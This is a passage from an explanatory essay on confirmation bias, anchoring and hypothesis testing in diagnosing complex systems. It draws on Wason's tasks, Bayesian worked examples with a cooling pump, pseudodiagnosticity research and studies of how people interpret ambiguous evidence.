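# Confirmation bias and anchoring in reasoning about complex systems

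## Confirmation bias, anchoring and the task of diagnosis

Confirmation bias and anchoring are two systematic errors in human judgment. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for a hypothesis one already holds and to interpret what one finds as support for it. Anchoring is the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just considered, even when that number is irrelevant. Both can mislead anyone trying to work out what has gone wrong inside something they cannot simply open and inspect, such as a patient, an aircraft or a chemical plant.

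Diagnosis is inferring a hidden cause from the available evidence. For example, an operator in a plant's control room may see a low-flow alarm on a cooling line. Either the pump has failed, or the pump is running normally and the flow sensor is faulty. The operator cannot see the water and has to infer the cause from the readings on the panel. If the pump has failed, equipment downstream is losing its cooling, and the operator should start a spare pump or shut the process down. If the sensor is faulty, a shutdown would stop a healthy plant unnecessarily.

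Diagnosis comes in the middle of a longer process. In *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance*, Woods, Pople and Roth (1990) describe how nuclear operators monitor the plant, notice something unexpected, look for a fault that would explain it, decide where to direct their limited attention, and plan a response. A wrong explanation undermines the steps that follow. For example, an operator who mistakenly concludes that a pump has failed can carry out the response to that failure correctly, even though the pump is working and the response is inappropriate.

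### Confirmation bias

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), the standard survey of the subject, defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor a person's existing beliefs, expectations or hypotheses. Psychologists had used the term for a variety of findings, and Nickerson wanted one general concept to cover them. He reviews the experiments, cases from practical life and proposed explanations, then considers whether the bias has any benefits.

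Nickerson counts evidence as confirming a hypothesis when people perceive it as making the hypothesis more credible. Much of the research is about how this perceived support can differ from real support. The definition leaves aside an old dispute among philosophers over what logically confirms a hypothesis. One puzzle in that dispute is whether a white shoe, which is neither black nor a raven, is evidence that all ravens are black.

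Nickerson distinguishes deliberate from unwitting case-building. A defence lawyer knowingly collects evidence for one side, as the job requires. Confirmation bias is mostly "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence" by people who believe they are weighing the matter fairly. Nickerson admits that the line is hard to draw in practice. An observer cannot easily tell whether an operator who skipped a check ignored it on purpose or never thought of it.

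Confirmation bias can also be motivated or unmotivated. The engineer who chose the pump may not want to hear that it has failed, so it would not be surprising if that engineer blamed the sensor. Francis Bacon described this motivated form in 1620, writing that the human understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, "draws all things else to support and agree with it". Bias is harder to explain in the operator on shift, who has no stake in which component is broken. Nickerson holds that it is well documented in such people too, for instance in Peter Wason's experiments, where participants tried to discover the rule behind three numbers. Wishful thinking therefore cannot fully explain the bias.

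Confirmation bias can also occur when the belief is true. An operator who correctly blames the pump can still be far surer than the readings justify. Later definitions are slightly wider than Nickerson's. Szaszi and Terry's glossary entry *Confirmation bias*, for example, includes recall, so remembering mainly the occasions when the pump did fail would also count.

### Two meanings of "anchoring"

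Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) gives the classic account of anchoring. People often estimate a quantity by adjusting from an initial value. They tend to adjust too little, so their estimates stay too close to that value and vary with it. In the best-known demonstration, the initial value came from a wheel of fortune.

Chapman and Johnson (2000) point out in *Incorporating the Irrelevant* that researchers have used "anchoring" to mean the procedure of showing someone a number, the effect of that number on the answer, and the mental process that produces the effect. They define anchoring as the effect, a final judgment that ends up too close to the anchor. This definition leaves open whether insufficient adjustment is the cause.

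Anchoring experiments also concentrate on numbers that carry no information, because moving an estimate toward an informative number can be reasonable. Suppose a plant operator has to estimate how much water has leaked from a tank. Moving toward 500 litres is sensible if a colleague who has seen the leak guesses that amount, but it is an error if the operator has merely read "500" in an unrelated work order. Using a plainly irrelevant number also rules out the explanation that people take it as a hint from the experimenter.

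Doctors commonly use "anchoring" to mean failing to reconsider a provisional diagnosis when conflicting information comes in. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, uses the word this way. A review of emergency care outside hospitals, *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, gives the example of a clinician who mistakes an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, for a heart attack and then cannot use the conflicting data to revise the diagnosis. No number is involved, so "early commitment" is a clearer name, and "anchoring" can be kept for the pull of a number on an estimate.

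*Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* describes an anchored physician as one who leaves the probability of a diagnosis too close to its starting value after new data arrive, and that description would fit the leak estimate nearly as well. But a first diagnosis usually rests on real evidence, so it deserves some weight, while an irrelevant number deserves none. An experiment in which a random number shifts people's estimates is therefore not evidence that doctors or operators cling to their first diagnosis, and a study of doctors who do so reveals little about how random numbers affect estimates.

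Confusing anchoring with confirmation bias affects how researchers interpret experiments. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, discuss an experiment in which a patient's own suggestion of a serious disease influenced physicians' diagnoses. They accept the result but object to interpreting it as anchoring, because a named disease, unlike an arbitrary number, gives the physician a hypothesis to confirm. The experimenters had not recorded what the physicians suspected before they heard the suggestion, so the data cannot show which process was at work.

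Martínez and Martínez propose comparing a suggested disease with a neutral cue, such as telling the doctor "you are the 47th patient today". Some doctors would give their hypotheses before the cue and others after it. They would also look at which tests the doctors order, since tests that could only support the suggested disease would point to confirmation bias. The design is sensible, but they use the term "anchor" somewhat loosely, still applying it to a triage label or another clinician's impression.

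Clinicians also use the term premature closure, which Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, define as accepting a result before fully verifying it. Someone who has committed early may stop investigating, or may continue but collect the wrong information. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, describes clinicians who fix on a hypothesis suggested by one early feature and then selectively gather information that reinforces it. In such cases, confirmation bias protects the hypothesis to which the clinician committed early.

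### Bayes' rule and the pump

To call any of this an error, one needs a standard for how far a piece of evidence ought to move a belief. Bayes' rule is that standard. With two rival hypotheses it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against its rival before the new observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

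Suppose that on this cooling line failed pumps have caused three low-flow alarms for every one that a faulty sensor has caused. When the alarm sounds, the odds are 3 to 1 for the pump, a probability of 75%. The operator now checks the electric current that the pump's motor is drawing and finds it normal. Most pump failures disturb the current, so a normal reading has a probability of only 0.2 if the pump has failed. If the sensor is the faulty part, the probability is 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and the odds become

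3 × 0.22 = 0.67 to 1

which is a probability of 40% for the pump. The same result comes from counting cases. Out of 400 alarms of this kind, the operator should expect roughly the following:

| Cause of the alarm | Normal current | Abnormal current | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed pump | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Faulty sensor | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The current is normal in 150 of the 400 cases, and the pump is at fault in 60 of those, or 40%. A normal reading makes the sensor the more likely cause but does not rule out the pump.

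Then the alarm sounds again. If the pump is still down, the flow is still low and the alarm will repeat. If the sensor is stuck at a low value, the alarm will repeat as well. Where the repeat is equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 0.67 to 1, and the operator should believe exactly what they believed before. Ten more alarms of the same kind would not change that. (If this type of sensor tended to fail intermittently, a steady run of alarms would be less likely under the sensor hypothesis, and the repeats would then favour the pump.)

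An observation is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio differs from 1. The repeated alarm fits the pump hypothesis well, but it isn't diagnostic because it fits the rival equally well. Nickerson reports that people often do the equivalent of considering only how probable the evidence is under their own hypothesis. An operator who asks "would a failed pump set off this alarm?" will answer yes every time it sounds. If the operator treats each repeat as doubling the odds, three repeats raise the operator's estimate of the probability of pump failure from 40% to 84%, even though they add no new information.

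Bias can enter this calculation at several points. An operator who never checks the motor current stays at 75%. One who checks it but is already convinced that the pump has failed may decide that failed pumps often leave the current normal, and put that probability at 0.6 instead of the correct 0.2, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Another may accept both probabilities and still move only from 75% to 65%. The probabilities are also estimates, so an irrelevant number can skew them as it can any other estimate. Operators don't keep such figures in their heads and rarely do the multiplication, but the rule is still useful for checking whether a belief has moved in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

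### What makes a system complex to diagnose

The pump example is simple because it has two hypotheses, one of which is true, and fixed probabilities. In *Complex Problem Solving*, Dörner and Funke (2017) say that complex systems differ in having many interdependent variables, change over time, variables that people cannot fully observe, and conflicting goals. Researchers in their field study people who try to run computer-simulated systems. The largest of these systems, a small town named Lohhausen, had more than 2,000 variables, and participants governed it as mayor for ten simulated years.

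Because the parts of a complex system depend on one another, one fault produces many symptoms, each of which could have other causes. A closed valve, a clogged filter or an upstream leak would also reduce the flow in the cooling line. The odds of 0.67 to 1 compare only the pump and the sensor, so they can be correct even when the real cause is a valve that nobody has considered.

The diagnostic value of a reading can depend on when it is taken. When cooling water stops, the equipment downstream warms up gradually. A normal temperature one minute after the alarm is almost as likely with a failed pump as with a faulty sensor, so it does little to distinguish between them. A normal temperature after twenty minutes would be strong evidence against pump failure. An operator who was reassured by the early reading and did not check again would miss this evidence.

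Some faults stay hidden because an operator or automatic device is already compensating for them. If a controller raises the inflow to a leaking tank, the level stays normal and the gauge doesn't show the leak. Kim, Yoon and Choi (1997), in *A Symptom Bookkeeping Aiding for Fault Diagnosis in Dynamic Systems*, call this symptom masking. Other symptoms can also override the one that matters, and once an operator's corrective action has worked, the operator has almost no opportunity to detect abnormal behaviour. They expect masking to be most frequent in emergencies, when operators diagnose and compensate at the same time.

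Instruments fail too. A sensor may give a false alarm or show a normal value when the pressure has dropped. Every reading is therefore evidence about both the plant and the instrument, so an operator can explain away almost any unwelcome reading by blaming the gauge. Sometimes that explanation is correct, as it may well be for the low-flow alarm, which makes the habit hard to criticise from outside.

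Faults can also occur together. The pump and the sensor may both have failed, and the odds between "pump" and "sensor" don't include that possibility. A system of ten components, each either working or broken, has 1,024 possible states, 45 of which have exactly two faults.

Anchoring can also lead people to underestimate the risk of failure in a system with many components. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people preferred a bet with a 50% chance of winning to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, with replacement, from a bag in which 10% of the marbles were red. The second bet had a 52% chance of winning. On their account, people start from the 10% and adjust upward too little. A nuclear reactor has the same structure, since it malfunctions if any essential component fails. With 100 independent essential components, each with a 1% chance of failure,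 the chance that at least one fails is 63%, and someone who starts from 1% is likely to estimate well below that. Applying the result to reactors is an inference, since the experiment tested only bets on marbles, but the probabilities are calculated the same way.

Dörner and Funke write that when a complex system demands too much of people, they tend to form more sweeping hypotheses, test them less and become more entrenched in them. They also reflect less on their own thinking and take quicker, riskier action. An operator in this state is at risk of a fixation error, which means failing to revise an assessment of a changing situation despite available evidence against it.

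## How people choose tests for a hypothesis

An operator who suspects a failed pump has to decide what to check next. Checking the motor current would help distinguish a failed pump from a faulty sensor, while waiting for the alarm to repeat would not. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice mainly with puzzles, because the experimenter knows the answer and can record every test a person makes.

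### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known puzzle comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, tested 29 psychology students individually. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The student had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and Wason said after each set whether it fitted. The students kept a written record, so they had nothing to memorise. They could try as many sets as they liked, but he asked them to use as few as possible and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, Wason said so and the student carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

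Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but his example, 2, 4, 6, suggests a much narrower one. Wason printed the record of a 19-year-old student who tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24 and finally 1, 3, 5. All four sets fitted his rule, and she announced that each number was two more than the one before. When Wason said that this was wrong, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. Her next rule was that neighbouring numbers always differed by the same amount, and the one after that was "adding a number, always the same one to form the next number". These last three rules were nearly the same rule in different words. She then tried 1, 4, 9, which has unequal gaps, and got the answer after 17 minutes.

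Six of the 29 students (21%) announced the correct rule on their first attempt. One never announced a rule, and the other 22 first announced a wrong one. Of those 22, ten gave the correct rule on their second attempt, nine announced at least one more wrong rule, and three made no further announcement.

The six successful students had tried eight sets on average before announcing anything, while the other 22 had tried fewer than four. Fifteen of those 22 had tried no set that conflicted with a reason they had given. The successful students also varied their sets more. One of them started with even numbers rising by two, moved to even numbers rising by four, and then tried (2, 6, 8), (8, 54, 98) and (1, 17, 23), dropping one feature of the original example after another.

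The unsuccessful students needed to hear "yes" to a set of numbers that their hypothesis excluded. If someone believes the numbers must go up by two, only a "yes" to a set such as 2, 4, 7 can refute that belief. A "no" to 6, 4, 2 cannot, because the belief also excludes 6, 4, 2.

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem does not look scientific. But he acknowledged that students used to number-series puzzles may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6. Ten participants succeeded on their second attempt, which suggests that many could eliminate a hypothesis once they knew it had rivals. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, list many later experiments that also found a preference for sets that fit the hypothesis, though people tested more widely when they had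 plenty of tries and no pressure to answer quickly.

### Why a person chose a test

The psychologist N. E. Wetherick objected in 1962 that nobody can tell from a set of numbers why a person chose it. Nickerson illustrates the objection with the set 3, 5, 7. A student might write it down because it fits "numbers going up by two" and take the "yes" as support. Another student might write down the same set to try to refute the hypothesis that the numbers have to be even, and the same "yes" would refute it. A set can also rule out hypotheses that the person never considered, so ruling out a hypothesis doesn't show that the person was trying to eliminate it.

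One student in Wason's records wrote 99, 101, 103 "to test the progression of two theory, using odd numbers". The set is an instance of her theory, but it also eliminates "consecutive even numbers". Even with her stated reason, it is hard to tell whether she meant to confirm her theory or rule out the alternative.

Wason replied with further analyses and new experiments, in which some participants showed that they understood falsification and many did not. In one study he asked people who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong. Most said they would keep producing sets that fitted their hypothesis, according to *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, an obituary by two of his former students (Evans and Johnson-Laird, 2003). These answers are better evidence than the sets themselves, because they describe people's plans directly. They show that most of these people did not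 know how to expose their error, but not that they wanted to hide it.

### When positive tests can expose an error

Klayman and Ha argue that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias is better described as a positive-test strategy. A positive test examines a case where the hypothesis predicts that the effect will occur, while a negative test examines one where it predicts that the effect will not. For someone who thinks the rule is "going up by two", 8, 10, 12 is a positive test and 2, 4, 7 is a negative one.

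The relationship between the cases the hypothesis covers and the cases the true rule covers determines whether each kind of test can reveal a mistake. There are five possible relationships, shown here for a person whose hypothesis is "going up by two".

| Hypothesis compared with the truth | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test expose the error? | Can a negative test expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
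| Too narrow (subset) | Any increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits |
| Too broad (superset) | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | No |
| Overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |
| Disjoint | Decreasing numbers (which the example 2, 4, 6 rules out) | Yes, every time | Yes: 6, 4, 2 fits |
| Identical | Going up by two | There is no error | There is no error |

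Wason designed his task so that the obvious hypotheses would be too narrow. In ordinary life, people may not know whether their hypothesis is too narrow or too broad. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell its products. Suppose that any visual advertising would work, including magazine advertisements. The commercials will succeed every time, and the manufacturer will discover its mistake only if it tries something it expects to fail. Now suppose that only prime-time commercials work. Advertising outside television will not reveal the mistake, because it will fail as expected. The manufacturer has to run more television commercials, which is the positive test, and see some of the daytime ones fail.

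"Seeking disconfirmation" can therefore mean either testing cases where one expects the effect to be absent or testing the cases most likely to prove one wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to falsify their theories, recommended the second. In Wason's task, the cases most likely to prove a person wrong are those where the person expects a "no", but in other tasks they often are not.

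For example, suppose a company has 1,000 pumps, of which 50 fail in a year. An engineer thinks the pumps that fail are the ones that run hot. There are 50 hot pumps, and 30 of them fail. The hypothesis is partly right, but 20 hot pumps keep working and 20 cool pumps fail. A randomly chosen hot pump has a 40% chance (20 in 50) of being a counterexample, while a randomly chosen cool pump has about a 2% chance (20 in 950).

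In general, when a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really have the property, the two kinds of mistake are equally numerous, and the rates at which tests uncover them are related by

error rate of positive tests / error rate of negative tests = (1 − p) / p

where p is the share of cases that have the property. With p at 5% the ratio is 19 to 1. At 50% the advantage disappears, and above that it reverses. Klayman and Ha argue that people usually investigate things that are uncommon, such as a disease or a fault, so positive tests are a good default.

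The engineer can also start with the pumps that failed and check whether they had been running hot. Klayman and Ha count this as a positive test too, because it examines a case known to have the property. Twenty of the 50 failed pumps ran cool, so the chance of a counterexample is again 40%. The engineer can learn from hot pumps that heat does not always lead to failure, and from failed pumps that pumps can fail without heat, so positive tests alone can reveal either kind of mistake.

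Wason's students could do only half of this, because they could propose sets they expected to fit the rule but could not ask Wason for more sets that did fit it. Those sets would soon have included one like 1, 4, 9. The assumption about size also failed. The true rule does describe a minority of sets, since about one in six random sets of three numbers is in increasing order, but "going up by two" covers a far smaller share.

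Changing the labels made the puzzle much easier. In an experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, the experimenter called each set of numbers "DAX" if the numbers increased and "MED" if they didn't. Participants used even fewer negative tests than usual, yet many more of them succeeded. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of each. When a set they expected to be MED turned out to be DAX, they could see that their DAX rule was too narrow. They succeeded because they had a second hypothesis to test, not because they were more willing to try to disprove the first.

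Which test is better also depends on which mistake does more harm. An employer that most fears hiring incompetent people should check on those it hired, which is a positive test of its selection criteria. A health service testing for a serious infectious disease should worry more about missed cases, so it should re-examine people who tested negative.

Real rules also have exceptions, so one hot pump that keeps running would not refute the engineer's hypothesis. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to such cases by calculating how much a test will change the tester's belief on average. Positive tests generally keep their advantage when the property is rare and the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as have the property. Favourable and unfavourable results contribute equally to the expected change in belief, which weakens the advice to look only for refutations. Klayman and Ha argue that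 people use positive tests by habit rather than by calculation, and that the habit works well until they meet a problem like Wason's.

### The four-card selection task

Wason devised another puzzle, the selection task, in which people choose evidence to test an if-then rule. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, B, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants pick the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four cards.

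The correct choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule does not require even numbers to have vowels behind them, and the B is irrelevant. Oaksford and Chater (1994) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* that in earlier experiments 46% of people chose the equivalent of A and 4, 33% chose A alone, 7% chose A, 4 and 7, and only 4% chose A and 7.

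The choice of A doesn't fit confirmation bias, which psychologists have often taken these figures to show. As Nickerson points out, a person who turns over the A risks finding an odd number, which would refute the rule, so choosing it is a proper test even by Popper's standard. Someone determined to avoid refutation would choose only the 4 or the B. The four common patterns, which account for 90% of participants, all include the A, so at least that many chose a card that could have proved the rule false.

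The positive-test strategy can explain why people mistakenly leave out the 7. Turning over the A and turning over the 4 are both positive tests, because the rule predicts an even number behind the A and the 4 is already known to be even. In the pump example, starting from the failed pumps was useful because the engineer wanted to know whether heat was the only cause. Here the 4 is useless because the rule allows any letter to be paired with an even number. Some participants may read "if" as "if and only if", as people often do in conversation, and for them the 4 would be a sensible choice.

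Oaksford and Chater go further and argue that the usual choices are rational. They treat the cards as samples from a larger population and ask which card should reduce a person's uncertainty most. In their example, an investigator tests the hypothesis that eating tripe always makes people sick against the alternative that tripe and sickness are unrelated. The investigator can question someone who has eaten tripe (the A card), someone who has not (the B), someone who feels sick (the 4) or someone who feels well (the 7).

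They measure uncertainty in bits, as

uncertainty = −Σ P(H) log₂ P(H)

where the sum runs over the possible hypotheses. Two equally likely hypotheses give an uncertainty of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information from a question is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty after the answer.

Suppose that tripe either always causes sickness or is unrelated to it, and that the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Suppose also that 10% of people have eaten tripe, and that 10% of those who haven't feel sick anyway. Among 100 people, ten have eaten tripe and nine of the other 90 are sick. If tripe always causes sickness, 10 of the 19 sick people have eaten it, or 53%. If tripe and sickness are unrelated, only 10% of the sick people have. Asking a sick person about tripe is therefore quite informative. Asking a well person is usually not very informative,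 because the answer will probably be "no" in either case. No well person has eaten tripe if it always causes sickness, and only 10% have if it is unrelated.

The table gives the expected information from each question. The last column repeats the calculation with 50% in place of both 10% figures.

| Person questioned | Equivalent card | Bits if tripe and sickness are rare (10%) | Bits if both are common (50%) |
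|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | A | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Feels sick | 4 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Has not eaten tripe | B | 0 | 0 |

When both properties are rare, the order of usefulness is A, 4, 7, B, which matches the order in which people tend to choose the cards. When both are common, the 7 is as useful as the A, and the 4 is nearly useless. The argument therefore depends on Oaksford and Chater's rarity assumption, that the properties people reason about are usually uncommon. They also accept that a good match between the model and people's choices shows only that the model organises the data well. The choices count as rational only if these properties really are usually uncommon in people's environment.

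One objection is that the instructions usually concern only the four cards on the table, for which A and 7 is the only right answer, whatever is rare elsewhere. Nickerson accepts this but thinks that people may bring to the laboratory a method that works outside it, where they rarely need to judge a claim about exactly four objects. Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that the model's measure of information was the wrong standard and that the model could not account for some experimental results, while Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater answered in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that an equivalent measure avoids the problem with the standard and that a modified model fits the disputed results.

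People do much better with familiar content. *Natural and Contrived Experience in a Reasoning Problem* (Wason and Shapiro, 1971) reports that ten of 16 students solved a version with everyday content, compared with two of 16 given an abstract version. The everyday rule was "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by train", and the cards showed destinations and means of transport. Most students given this version saw that they had to check the card marked "car". People also do well when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, because they know what a violation would look like and whom to check.

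It is even uncertain how much people reason when they choose cards. Evans and Ball (2010), in *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?*, discuss the view that some cards attract attention before any conscious thought and that people then invent reasons for choosing them. Because the failure to choose the 7 has so many possible explanations, it is weak evidence that people seek confirmation. Nickerson himself claims only that confirmation bias is one of several factors in the task.

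### Pseudodiagnosticity

In the puzzles so far, people test one hypothesis, but diagnosis usually means comparing at least two. Pseudodiagnosticity is the tendency to collect information about the favoured hypothesis when people need information about its rival to compare them.

Suppose a machine is vibrating and running hot, and the cause is either a worn bearing or a misaligned shaft, which are equally common. A mechanic knows that 80% of worn bearings cause vibration and can look up one more figure.

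| | Worn bearing | Misaligned shaft |
|---|---|---|
| Causes vibration | 80% | ? |
| Causes high temperature | ? | ? |

Most people in this position ask how often worn bearings cause high temperature. On the standard analysis, they should ask how often misaligned shafts cause vibration, because the likelihood ratio compares that figure with the 80% for worn bearings. If the figure is 20%, vibration is four times as likely with a worn bearing as with a misaligned shaft. If it is 90%, vibration is slightly more likely with a misaligned shaft, even though 80% had looked like strong support for a worn bearing. Learning that 70% of worn bearings run hot leaves the table without a misaligned-shaft figure for either symptom.

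*On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes a version of this problem that Kern and Doherty gave to 65 advanced medical students in 1982. A patient on an imaginary island had a fever and a rash, and two diseases were about equally common there. The students saw that 84% of people with one disease had a rash, and could peel off one of three stickers to reveal another figure. Each student worked on two problems, and only 11 of the 65 chose both times to see what percentage of people with the other disease had the symptom.

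One possible explanation is that people assume the percentages in a row add up to 100. If 84% of patients with one disease have a rash, they may assume that 16% of patients with the other disease have one, and see no need to check. Doherty and colleagues therefore prominently told 155 students that the figures could add up to any total. The students chose better than participants in most of the earlier studies, but the effect remained.

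People choose much better questions when they can see how common a feature is under both hypotheses. In an experiment by Skov and Sherman, participants had to find out whether an invisible creature was a "Glom" or a "Fizo". They saw, for example, that 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wore hula hoops, while 28% of Gloms and 32% of Fizos ate iron ore. They strongly preferred to ask about features whose two percentages were far apart, such as wearing hula hoops. Doherty and colleagues conclude that people can recognise a diagnostic question when they have both percentages, but often don't think to look for the second when they have only one.

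Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, challenge the standard analysis. The machine is already known to be running hot, so the frequency of high temperature under either fault is relevant too. They also reject the idea that a single figure is useless until someone supplies its partner. A mechanic who knows nothing about the other three frequencies can treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives each an average of 50%. The probability of a worn bearing is then

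0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62%

and the mechanic should ask for whichever figure is most likely to correct a wrong choice. If only 10% of worn bearings run hot, the probability of a worn bearing drops to 24%. If 90% of misaligned shafts cause vibration, it drops only to 47%. Averaged over all possible answers, asking about worn bearings and heat raises the mechanic's chance of naming the right fault by 6 percentage points. Asking about misaligned shafts and vibration raises it by only 1.5.

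So the supposedly biased question can be the better one. When the known figure is below 50%, asking about the rival hypothesis is better, and participants' choices shifted the same way. In the experiments, 59% asked about the same hypothesis when the known figure was 65%, and 57% asked about the rival when it was 35%. Crupi and colleagues conclude only that these experiments cannot distinguish good judgment from bias, not that people are good judges of diagnostic value.

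Their result depends on the mechanic knowing nothing about the faults beforehand, a condition the experimenters created deliberately by using imaginary diseases. A real mechanic may already know that most faults make a machine vibrate. The mechanic then doesn't need to look up how often a misaligned shaft causes vibration, but still has to remember to use that knowledge.

### Logical and psychological confirmation

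Nickerson distinguishes logical confirmation, the support a result actually gives a hypothesis, from psychological confirmation, the support a person thinks it gives. Experimenters who write that a participant received "confirming" feedback often don't specify which kind they mean.

A student believes the rule is "going up by two" and learns that 8, 10, 12 fits. The answer eliminates some rivals, such as the rule that the second number is twice the first. But 8, 10, 12 was also certain to fit the true rule, "any increasing numbers", so the likelihood ratio between the two rules is 1. After several such answers the student feels confident, but the answers don't justify most of that confidence. Nickerson suggests that confirmation bias may be best understood as a tendency to seek evidence that increases one's confidence, whether or not it should.

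Experiments on judging personality show the same gap. Mark Snyder and William Swann asked some people to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert, and others whether a stranger was an introvert. Those looking for an extrovert often chose questions such as what the person would do to liven up a party. An introvert can answer that almost as well as an extrovert, and the questioner can easily take either answer as evidence of extroversion. Klayman and Ha do not blame positive testing, because "Are you shy?" is also a positive test for someone who suspects an introvert, and introverts and extroverts will tend to answer it differently. In later studies, people generally asked questions of this kind when they had the chance.

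These experiments support a narrower conclusion than Wason drew from his. People prefer to examine cases where they expect the effect, and they often don't consider what they would see if a rival hypothesis were true. The experiments do not show that people avoid evidence that could prove them wrong. Participants also had nothing at stake, so the results reveal little about what people do when a mistake would have serious consequences or embarrass them.

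The operator at the cooling line can test the pump hypothesis by checking the motor current or by waiting for another alarm. Both are positive tests, but only the motor current check is diagnostic.

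## How people read evidence once they hold a belief

Confirmation bias can affect how people interpret a test result as well as which test they choose. An operator who chooses a good test, such as checking the pump's motor current, may still explain away the result. The bias can change what people see in an unclear result and how much weight they give a clear one. People sometimes keep a conclusion after learning that the evidence for it was false.

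### Ambiguous evidence

In a 1983 experiment described in *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999), John Darley and Paget Gross asked 70 undergraduates to judge the school abilities of a nine-year-old girl. One group read that her parents were college graduates with white-collar jobs and watched a video of her playing in a prosperous neighbourhood. The other read that her parents were high school graduates with blue-collar jobs and watched the same girl playing in a poor neighbourhood. Half of each group then estimated her reading level. The other half first watched a second video, the same for everyone, in which she answered test questions with mixed success.

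| Average estimate of reading level (school grade) | Background only | Background and test video |
|---|---|---|
| Prosperous background | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| Poor background | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| Gap | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The gap between the two groups' estimates more than doubled, even though they saw identical answers, which one would expect to narrow it. The students apparently took the girl's successes as typical if they expected her to do well, and her mistakes as typical if they didn't. They were watching a recording, so they could not have influenced her performance, as a teacher or interviewer might. Darley and Gross also created the expectations themselves, so the result does not depend on earlier differences in how people read such evidence.

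People can often reasonably use what they already believe to interpret something unclear. A teacher who knows that a pupil understands the subject can sensibly give a vague exam answer the benefit of the doubt. According to Rabin and Schrag, the error comes when the teacher then treats the good mark as new evidence that the pupil understands the subject. The mark partly reflects the teacher's earlier opinion, so the teacher is counting that opinion twice. An operator makes the same error if they suspect that a pump is faulty, read a pressure needle flickering between "normal" and "low" as "low" because of that suspicion, and then treat the low reading as further evidence that the pump is faulty.

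An early guess can also stop people from recognising something obvious. Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures that gradually came into focus. The pictures sharpened at the same pace and reached the same final focus for everyone, but some people started watching when the blur was severe and others when it was slight. Fewer than a quarter of those who started at severe blur eventually identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who started at slight blur, even though the first group had seen everything the second group saw and more. Nickerson reports that the first group held on to wrong guesses even when the picture was clear enough for someone seeing it for the first time to recognise.

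This experiment is weaker evidence of misreading than the one with the schoolgirl, because people may have stopped looking carefully once they had an answer, which can be a sensible way to save effort. Rabin and Schrag also cite the psychologist Gideon Keren, who noted a lack of confirmation bias in visual perception and concluded that the bias depends on evidence that needs interpretation. For example, an operator is more likely to misjudge what a flow of 40 litres a minute implies about the pump than to misread the number on a digital display.

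Complex systems also produce many small irregularities that people normally ignore. In Nickerson's account of hypochondria, the body constantly produces minor sensations, and someone who suspects a particular illness begins to notice the ones that fit it. Learning more about the illness can make this worse, because the person then has more symptoms to look for. An operator who suspects a pump is faulty could similarly start to hear something wrong in its ordinary noise.

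Memory can distort the evidence further. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn gave children and young adults evidence that conflicted with a theory they favoured. When she later asked them to recall the theory and the evidence, they tended to remember the two as fitting together better than they had, some by misremembering the evidence and others by misremembering their own theory.

### Illusory correlation

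People often find a fault by noticing that two things tend to happen together. An illusory correlation is a perceived relationship between two things that are unrelated, or less closely related than the person thinks. Loren and Jean Chapman studied it in the late 1960s using drawings of human figures, which some clinicians used to assess personality. They showed participants drawings, each with two statements about the person who had drawn it. The Chapmans had paired the drawings and statements so that they were unrelated, but participants still reported the relationships they expected to see. Rabin and Schrag note that the Chapmans found such errors among clinicians as well as laypeople.

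Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky suggested that illusory correlation may partly explain the belief that damp weather makes arthritis worse. Suppose a patient keeps a diary for 100 days.
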